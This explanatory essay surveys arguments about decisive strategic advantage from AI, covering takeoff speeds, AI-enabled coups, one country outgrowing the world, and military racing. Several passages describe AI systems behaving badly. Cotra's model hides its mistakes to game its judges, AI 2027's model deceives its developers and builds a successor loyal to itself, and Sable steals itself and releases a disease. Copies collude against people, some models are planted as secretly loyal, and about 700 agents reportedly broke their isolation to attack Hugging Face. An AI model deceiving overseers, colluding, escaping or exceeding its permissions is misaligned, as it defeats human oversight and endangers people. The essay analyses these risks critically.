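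In a July 2022 essay, Cotra gave a reason why the copies might not be loyal. She imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, by having people score its work on many kinds of task. People misjudge some of that work, so Alex gets the highest scores by doing whatever its judges will reward, including hiding its mistakes. She called this playing the training game. Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on research, and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Eventually the copies could achieve their goals more reliably by taking control than by pleasing their judges. Cotra presented this as what would happen without specific countermeasures. Her warning is about a particular way of training AI, and it applies less to developers who look for this behaviour and can detect it.

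### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons for pessimism published in June 2022, relies on the dangerous system thinking far better than people do. He argues that even if a cautious developer builds such a system safely, others will build their own within months or a few years, and one unsafe system is enough to kill everybody. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* explains that the first AGI might therefore have to prevent any more from being built. Yudkowsky called such an action a pivotal act.

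His usual example was a machine that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He didn't recommend this, and used it only to show how drastic the act would have to be. Destroying the chips would require something very like a decisive strategic advantage, because the machine would have to defeat every government that wanted to keep them. It would also have to keep watch, since factories could make new ones.

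Yudkowsky argued that nobody had found a weak pivotal act, meaning one that an AI too limited to be dangerous could perform and that would still protect the world from later AIs. If such an act existed, he thought, people could probably do it already without AI. This is a strong challenge to hopes of ending the race with a modest system, but it assumes that a single act must solve the problem. Many smaller contributions from limited AI, such as better computer security, reliable ways to verify a treaty and progress on alignment, might together buy enough time.

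Yudkowsky also thought it would be a mistake to rely on different AIs to check one another. He argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could work out how the others would behave and make bargains that people could neither join nor enforce, so they would effectively act as one. Karnofsky had assumed that the AIs would cooperate, while Yudkowsky argued that cooperation would follow from their intelligence, though no one has tested this on machines of that ability.

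### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to a general audience. They argued that AI systems will end up with strange goals because developers train the systems and don't write their goals. Their main analogy is evolution, which shaped people to have as many descendants as possible. Knowing this doesn't make people want that many descendants. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten's review gave the example that hardly any men rush to donate to sperm banks.

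In the book's takeover story, a model called Sable thinks using an enormous number of chips at once. It steals a copy of itself, runs more copies on other people's computers, and acquires money and human helpers. Then it releases an engineered disease, which leaves people dependent on AI for treatments while machines take over more of their work. This is much closer to Karnofsky's picture, in which many copies need human help for a long time, than to Yudkowsky's 2006 story, in which one mind gets nanotechnology in a week.

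Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher Will MacAskill both objected that it relies on a sudden jump in ability but does little to show that one would happen. The jump matters to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity gets only one try, because gradual progress would let developers learn from weaker systems, as Garfinkel expected. Yudkowsky had already told Christiano that a machine that cannot yet win will wait. Practice on weaker systems should help, but developers would still face a last step they had not tested.

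### How quickly the copies could appear

The workforce Karnofsky described would appear as soon as human-level AI exists. Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, modelled the period leading up to that point in a 2023 report on takeoff speeds. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20 percent of the economy's mental tasks and AI that can do all of them. In his model, the length of takeoff depends on how much more effective computing power (the number of chips multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) is needed to train the second kind of AI than the first, and on how fast the world's effective computing power grows.

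Suppose the second kind needs 10,000 times as much effective computing power as the first. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, getting from the first to the second takes four years. But AI that does 20 percent of the work, and later 50 percent, speeds up the design of chips and algorithms and attracts more investment. If this raises average growth to a hundredfold a year, the transition takes two years. Davidson's median was about three years, and he gave roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than one. His model therefore produces a fast takeoff without any sudden discovery, though it does not show who would be ahead at the end.

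It is unclear whether copies could keep improving AI if the supply of chips stopped growing. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers algorithms that help mainly at large scale. In his hypothetical example, one method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Some past progress in algorithms may therefore have depended on growth in computing power, in which case progress would slow without that growth. Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their computing power changes little in that time. He wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

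### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story of this kind month by month. The leader is an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose American rivals are three to nine months behind. Early in 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, and from then on the leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, stays about two months behind. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its newest model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they do as many hours of thinking as 15 million people. A two-month lead gives each copy over eight years of thinking time before DeepCent reaches the same point, although experiments run no faster than before.

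OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that the model is deceiving them, and a committee must decide whether to stop using it. In one ending the committee carries on because DeepCent is so close behind, and the model designs a successor loyal to the model itself. The American and Chinese systems later negotiate a treaty that puts a jointly built AI in charge of keeping the peace, and this AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other ending the committee slows down, the government gives OpenBrain its rivals' computing power, and safer systems bargain with the Chinese AI from a stronger position.

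In the first ending, neither OpenBrain nor the United States gains a decisive advantage over China. Their lead is small, which discourages the committee from stopping. Humans lose because the machines on both sides make a deal, much as the two computers do in *Colossus*.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have revised the dates several times. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI good enough to replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

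The largest revision came on November 10, 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecast mainly because METR's new study of Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. These revisions to how fast AI will improve don't make it any likelier that one project will leave the others behind.

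### What the agents can do

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 are the most detailed on how much AI research the copies do today. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

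Suppose a project consists of five consecutive tasks, and an agent has a 46 percent chance of completing each one. It would finish the whole project unaided about 2 percent of the time. If three copies attempt each task independently and someone can tell which attempt worked, the chance of completing each task rises to 84 percent, and the chance of finishing the project rises to about 42 percent. Running several cheap copies can therefore make up for their unreliability, but only where the results are easy to check.

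People still do much of the checking. According to OpenAI's earlier report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI added that computing power may become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such data refute the forecasts of an imminent takeoff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with projections from METR's time horizons. By his account, the projections implied that the best models in early September would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks 26.7 hours long. His estimate for OpenAI's internal work was about 12 minutes, shorter by a factor of 133.

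The two figures measure different things. METR's tasks have checkable answers, whereas researchers' requests are often vague and some may be impossible. Researchers may also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the lower figure is probably more informative for judging the power step, since taking over the world would be a long, messy task with opponents and no checkable answer.

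### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to ifeng's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the revised forecasts, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

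METR stressed that the 80 percent was a guess. It had concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's similar change came a year later and may be the same one-off improvement. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models explained most of the acceleration in its measures. People outside Anthropic can't yet rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

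A language model learns to predict text during pretraining, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

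There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the sevenfold acceleration, even though it resembles the start of an intelligence explosion. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that the improvements people made over that time all arrived together in the spring. The figures fit this well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He adds that the test used little data, and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

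Loss also leaves out the later training that teaches models to reason and write code, as Anthropic's chief scientist noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve. Broader measures of ability do not show the same break. On December 5 METR hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

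Even if METR's guess is right, a speed-up of 1.7 times would put a company further ahead only of rivals that get less help from AI. The company would make about 20 months of ordinary progress in a year. A rival with no help from AI would fall about eight months further behind each year, but one whose own models sped it up 1.5 times would lose only about two and a half. Rivals currently have good coding models too. The gap would grow much faster if the leader kept a far better model to itself and its speed-up continued to rise.

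### Seven hundred agents in one attack

Karnofsky's assumption that copies would coordinate had little evidence behind it in 2022. In the summer of 2026, many of OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission during a test of their hacking skills. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated on a message board, and about 700 joined a break-in lasting several days at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days and published their account as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

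InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that the agents pursued goals none of them could have reached alone. This is good evidence that copies of a model can find one another, agree on an aim and divide the work, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. It also weakens the hope that separate copies will act as independent checks on each other.

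According to METR, however, the agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. That is much closer to the motive of Cotra's Alex, who tries to please the judges, than to a plan to gain power. About 500 of the agents that communicated did not join the attack, so copies do not automatically act as a single agent. The test was also about hacking, so breaking into a computer system was much closer to their assignment than it would have been for agents doing office work.

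The agents also had no safe base of the kind Karnofsky thought a takeover would need, and people could still switch things off. When OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its own research systems, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training and stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. The computing power assigned to them fell by 59 percent in the following week, and other models took up about 85 percent of what was freed. A company can stop one model quickly, but a population of hostile copies would be harder to stop if it had spread to several companies and governments, each with work it did not want to interrupt.

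## Companies and countries that use AI to take control

A population of AI copies could be dangerous even if it obeyed orders, if only a few people gave them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar asked how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. Tom Davidson, who had modelled takeoff speeds at Open Philanthropy, was by then at the research group Forethought. He and his colleagues thought the most likely plotters were heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

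### Why rulers have needed so many people

In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most wait to see who is winning. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. They may also gather the generals, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait to see if anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way, because the soldiers who prefer the old government don't know that they are the majority.

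An elected leader can also remove the limits on his power one at a time, by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state. He thought mature democracies were much better protected against military coups than against this slower method.

Anyone who seizes power still needs soldiers to enforce orders, officials to carry them out and workers to keep the economy going. One military government in Ghana was so unpopular that it eventually handed power back. Davidson and his colleagues argue that sufficiently capable AI would remove this limit, because a ruler could use it to replace people who refuse to cooperate.

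Bostrom thought that fear of being shut out by their own partners would help restrain human groups from seizing power. But a leader whose followers are machines has few partners, so this fear would do less to restrain such a leader.

### Three ways to get there

One risk factor is an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be, so a president can't count on them to help with a coup. Robots that replaced soldiers would have whatever loyalties people gave them. Davidson imagined tension with China pushing the United States to deploy such robots quickly, while the president insisted that they should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief and military equipment has always done what it is told. Davidson thought this arrangement clearly went against the Constitution's intent, but he was not confident that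 its wording ruled it out. A president could seize power this way without a brilliant strategy or much secrecy.

The head of a company has no such authority, so he would have to hide his plan. He could replace his researchers with AI systems that answer to him and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him as well. Each generation would pass on this loyalty until the army was using the company's systems. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. This shows that someone can plant a hidden aim in a model, but it is weaker evidence that the aim would survive many generations of retraining and hostile inspection. The plot is most plausible if the company's AI is far better than anything the inspectors have, so it partly depends on the company first gaining a large lead.

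Davidson thought it could be enough for 10 percent of a military force to be secretly loyal if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is Singh's argument again, but human soldiers hesitate because they are unsure about one another, whereas machines would do so only if their designers had made inaction the default. The designers could instead tell them to defend the legal government, but that has its own danger, since the machines would have to decide for themselves which government was legal.

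The third risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it for political strategy, hacking or weapons design. Davidson was much less sure that this would be enough to take control without loyal systems in the army or the government. He thought its most obvious use was to get advice on how to put loyal systems there. The alternative was for hidden automated factories to build weapons that could beat the army, which would work only if the more extreme claims about superintelligence are true.

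Davidson expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at programming or mathematics, because a computer can check answers in those two fields, while nobody can rerun a political crisis many times and score the results.

### Safeguards and what could go wrong with them

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit their models for hidden loyalties, monitor what the models do, disclose what the models are capable of and stop insiders from tampering with training. They also want governments to oversee the developers, and terms of service to be enforced by technical means. A leader determined to seize power could remove some of these safeguards. But they think many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. They also think even powerful people have a reason to support the safeguards, since they can't know in advance who would win.

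A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 over the military use of Claude has already tested the terms of service. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks within hours. Having several suppliers protects a country against a plot by any one of them, but it also lets a government that dislikes one company's restrictions switch to another.

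Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why the makers of fighter planes had never staged a coup. Davidson answered that they need soldiers to use their weapons, and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons remove the need for soldiers, and an AI company that supplied the whole military would not need to conspire with anyone. Filan's objection therefore remains strong as long as people operate most weapons and armies buy from several companies.

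Readers raised other problems in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*. One worried that leaders who took the warning seriously would use it to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Another pointed out that limiting control to a few trusted people doesn't stop a hacker from impersonating one of them or secretly changing the training code.

A third reader argued that preventing coups might do harm. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human dictator would destroy a tenth of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is 20 percent, the expected loss is 20 percent, so a dictator who was certain to prevent it would be better. The reply was that a human coup succeeds only if the AI obeys its leader and gives him the power it has seized. AI that obedient would probably not have taken over anyway, so the coup mostly replaces futures in which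 nobody takes over. The plotter also makes an AI takeover easier, because he has to trust the AI and can't ask people who oppose him to check it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the broader criticism that evidence of concentrated power is not enough to show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who expects a catastrophe also has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and his colleagues argue that strikes and refusals stop working when the ruler no longer needs the people who strike or refuse. Their argument applies only once machines can do most of those people's work, including the physical part, and machines can't do that yet.

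### The strongest models stay inside the companies

Exclusive access is the risk factor with the most evidence so far. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agent work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

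Mills reported that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some wanted to stop training new ones. One proposal was for the companies to keep the strongest models and let outsiders benefit through products for science or business. That might be safer if the main worry is misuse by the public, but it would also give a few executives sole control over the most capable systems, which is what Davidson and his colleagues warn about. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

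The present situation is still some way from a coup, since at least two companies have such models and their employees use them and talk to journalists. The companies are keeping the models internal partly because they are hard to control, and insiders described some that hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it. A plotter would be unwise to rely on them. Davidson worries that a plotter might do so anyway, wrongly believing that his AI was loyal, and could then carry out the coup and later lose power to the AI.

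Companies also release their models in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to let only trusted testers use its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities at first. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, called Glasswing a useful precedent but noted that a private company was using its own criteria to decide who could protect themselves. The post also predicted that competitors would soon have similar abilities, which would end the exclusive access but let more small groups cause disruption.

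Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (Axios, 2026) that safety checks should no longer happen mainly at public release. Checks at that point miss models that a company never releases. She also recommended outside audits and a government agency with enough technical skill to question the companies in detail.

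In 2014 Bostrom asked how many people's wishes would control the winning project, and he left open whether it would be a large research programme, a small group or a lone hacker. Training now costs so much that a lone hacker is unlikely to build the winning system, though he could still steal it. Bostrom used the Manhattan Project to show that a project could answer to far more people than it employed. Davidson and his colleagues describe the opposite, a project that belongs to a democracy throughout but ends up serving one person's wishes. In their illustrative story, the American government puts one man in charge of a national AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him, and the army later adopts systems that are secretly loyal to him.

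### Outgrowing everyone else

A dictator in Washington or Beijing would control one country, and other states could still resist him. Davidson and his colleagues thought that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI, and would then need a way to overpower the other countries. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson explored a way to do this without fighting, in which one country's economy becomes so much larger than all the others that it has a decisive strategic advantage.

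Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output, as the United States does, and its economy starts to double every year while the rest of the world goes on doubling every twenty years. At first it produces a third as much as everyone else combined, and after t years the ratio of its output to theirs is 2^(0.95t)/3. The country has 90 percent of world output when this ratio reaches nine. That requires 2^(0.95t) to equal 27, which takes about five years. The table starts from today's world output of about $120 trillion.

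| Years | Country's output ($ trillion) | Rest of the world ($ trillion) | Country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| 1 | 60 | 93 | 39% |
| 2 | 120 | 96 | 55% |
| 3 | 240 | 100 | 71% |
| 4 | 480 | 103 | 82% |
| 5 | 960 | 107 | 90% |

The arithmetic is simple, but several things could stop an economy from doing this:

- **Trade dependence.** No country makes everything it needs. Davidson's main example is computer chips, whose production depends on essential steps in many countries. If cutting itself off reduced the country's output to a third and hurt nobody else, it would reach 90 percent about 20 months later. This assumes that it could go back to doubling every year without its suppliers, which is doubtful.
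- **Raw materials.** After five years the country produces 32 times as much as at the start. If it uses a quarter of the world's metal today and its use grows in step with its output, it would need eight times as much as the whole world uses now. New mines take years to open, and many of the best deposits are abroad.
- **Imitation.** If the rest of the world learns to double every year too, the country's share stops rising. It would stop at 39 percent if the others caught on after one year, and at 55 percent after two. Chinese AI models have been about seven months behind American ones, which would leave the leader with only a third of world output. Copying factories takes longer than copying software, so the real delay would probably be greater.
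- **Sabotage.** The country would pass half of world output after 20 months, and nobody could miss the amount of building involved. Rivals that expected to become permanently weaker would have a reason to attack its power grid or data centres early. Davidson deliberately left military intervention out of his analysis.

In Davidson's own argument, a leading economy can pull further ahead even if every economy is on the same growth path. Once AI and robots can do the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. In his simplified model, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a larger economy grows faster and the gap widens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about any group with an early economic lead. As Davidson acknowledges, most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

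Even in this model, the United States could not outgrow the rest of the world with a quarter of world output. The other countries could trade among themselves, and their combined economy would be three times as large and grow faster. The leader needs more than half of world output. Davidson thought the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. An eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States roughly 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

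Davidson thought imitation was the strongest objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI might tell German workers how to build robots in a German factory, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. He thought a coalition of allies might block such sales to an authoritarian rival, as allies already do with advanced chips, and that a small group that had seized power might block them to everyone.

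A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought Davidson was overestimating leaks, because once AI does the research, no human employees will know the secrets and foreign governments won't be able to place human spies in the company. The commenter thought even a small nation with a big enough head start could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. The argument about leaks is a good one for research secrets, but customers could still learn how a robot works by taking it apart.

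If the leader succeeded, others might catch up once it reached the limits of technology and stopped growing. Davidson suggested the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He wasn't sure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources.

American officials have a more modest aim. The White House paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), named after Kenneth Pomeranz's book on how Europe's economy pulled away from China's, quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race. Leading the world in AI is much easier than producing more than everyone else combined. Even 90 percent of world output would not necessarily give a country a decisive advantage, because a rival with a small share of the remainder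 could still afford enough nuclear missiles to deter an attack.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson thought it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need to monopolize the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the available computing power. Its AI would then do nearly all of the world's mental work, but the company would also need machines and factories. The world has about $400 trillion worth of these, far more than any company could buy.

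The company would therefore have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its stock of machines doubles every month, it will have $512 trillion worth by then, more than the rest of the world. But Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion worth after nine months. He later added that the company might have AI far more capable than AGI by then, which made faster doubling more plausible.

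A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals, because one management decides what to sell. But it would also have to keep its own government from intervening during the nine months it spent building an industrial base that it could convert into military power.

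## Decisive military advantage in national security debate

Writers on national security usually ask a narrower question than Bostrom did, namely whether AI could give a state a decisive military advantage, the ability to defeat or disarm its rivals with losses it would accept. A state could have this advantage without governing anybody else, and might have it over one rival but not another.

### From a ruling machine to a winning state

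Bostrom's vocabulary appeared in a military journal before his argument about leads did. In *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), published in a Marine Corps University journal, the military theorist Ben Zweibelson argued that the armed forces were thinking about AI mainly as a better tool for a human operator. He was more concerned about a machine that could make decisions for a whole defence department or society. Such a machine might free the world from war, or set off a catastrophic war between those who had one and those still building one.

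The second possibility stretches Bostrom's term, since no singleton exists while a rival can still fight a war to build its own. But Zweibelson was right that the prospect of permanent peace under one authority gives everyone outside it a reason to fight now. He also assumed that the machine would be in charge, and doubted that people could understand its strategies, let alone direct them.

A year later, a much more influential work described a government, rather than an AI system, gaining the decisive advantage. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that superintelligence would give its owner "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than ten years.

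Aschenbrenner's main illustration was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its positions, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, stealth and sensors. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion was rapid.

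The table shows how many years of ordinary military progress a lead is worth if AI speeds up that progress.

| Lead | Progress 10 times as fast | 40 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| 7 months | 6 years | 23 years | 58 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 80 years | 200 years |

A century of progress in a decade is ten times the usual speed, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, enough to match the coalition's lead in the Gulf War, as Aschenbrenner claims. The average Chinese lag in Epoch AI's measurements is seven months, which at that speed equals only about six years of ordinary progress. For seven months to match the coalition's lead, military technology would have to advance about 40 times as fast as usual, including building and testing.

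Aschenbrenner's argument is Kokotajlo's 2019 argument with a state as the winner, and it has the weakness that Kokotajlo found in 2021. When research speeds up for everyone, a lead measured in months shrinks unless the leader keeps most of its discoveries to itself. Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories were so insecure that China could steal their key algorithms or the finished model, and he wanted the government to tighten their security. His claim that a lead of months could be decisive therefore assumes that the United States keeps its secrets.

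The Gulf War is also not an entirely straightforward example. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in the 1990s that the coalition's technology was so devastating because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, and that a more skilled army would have suffered much less. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. When the United States removed him in 2003, it took Baghdad in three weeks and then spent years fighting insurgents armed with roadside bombs. Bostrom's use step requires more than winning battles with few losses.

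Aschenbrenner responded to the objection that nuclear deterrence would still hold. He expected better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. He did not estimate how long any of this would take to build, beyond saying that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance.

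He also thought a treaty would be too unstable to rely on. Any country that broke it could race through an intelligence explosion and win, and every country would fear that another was about to. He instead wanted the democracies to have a comfortable lead and use some of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. That pause would leave 18 months of a two-year lead but only one month of a seven-month lead.

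### The coalition, the commission and the Action Plan

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead by securing its supply of chips and denying chips to its adversaries. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote his hope that the coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left no country able to match the United States. Amodei also wanted the coalition to attract support by sharing the benefits of AI with countries that backed it.

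He returned to the subject in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong and cheap model. He argued that if export controls kept China from getting millions of chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most powerful systems. He was unsure how long this would last, but thought that AI that helps build better AI might make the lead durable. Older versions of the argument used this feedback to explain how one side gained its lead, and he also used it to explain how that side might keep it.

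In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

The argument had changed a good deal since 2014. Bostrom had worried that the first superintelligence might turn against the people who built it. In the commission's recommendation, the winner is a state that owns and directs the system, because an uncontrolled system would give the United States no advantage. The plan therefore took for granted the control that Bostrom treated as the hardest problem. Bostrom's worry was a reason for caution, but the main fear was now that someone else would build the machine first, which is a reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner is a partial exception, since he discussed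 the control problem at length and treated it as one reason for wanting a long lead.

"Dominance" in the Action Plan does not have to mean a decisive military advantage. Much of the plan concerned building data centres and exporting American AI to allies, and a government that expected to rule by being the only one with a superintelligence would hardly want to export its AI. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the essayist Govind Pimpale thought the plan's language matched Aschenbrenner's, but noted that the government had shown no sign of centralising AI development as Aschenbrenner predicted.

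### If the advantage is real, racing for it is dangerous

Katzke and Futerman reply to the racing argument by accepting its premises. They say superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage only if the leap in military power were sudden and defeated nuclear deterrence. Rivals could keep pace with a gradual leap or interfere while it was happening. Katzke and Futerman then ask what a race would be like if both conditions held.

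A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack while it still can. Katzke and Futerman imagine a government launching a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, because it judges this less risky than letting the racing state finish its project. The racing state escapes this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, if it can hide an enormous project, or if its rivals think they might win the race themselves, in which case its own victory is no longer assured.

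The state might also lose control of its own system. A machine able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped, and the sudden leap that the racing argument depends on would leave the least time to check whether the machine is safe. Finally, whoever controlled the machine at home could use it against courts, legislatures and voters, a danger that Davidson and his colleagues later examined in detail.

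Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that nobody raced, and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it were sure the other would hold back. Which dilemma applies depends on how a government rates its chances. Suppose it values winning alone at 100, mutual restraint at 60 and disaster at 0. If it has an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the three dangers in turn, its chance of getting past all three is 51 percent, so racing is worth 51 and restraint is better. With a 90 percent chance each time, racing is worth 73, and the government will race even if it is sure its rival would hold back.

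The numbers are invented, but they show why the argument may not persuade the people it is meant for. Officials and executives who run such a project are likely to be more confident than most that they can control it, and that confidence makes a trust dilemma look to them like a prisoner's dilemma.

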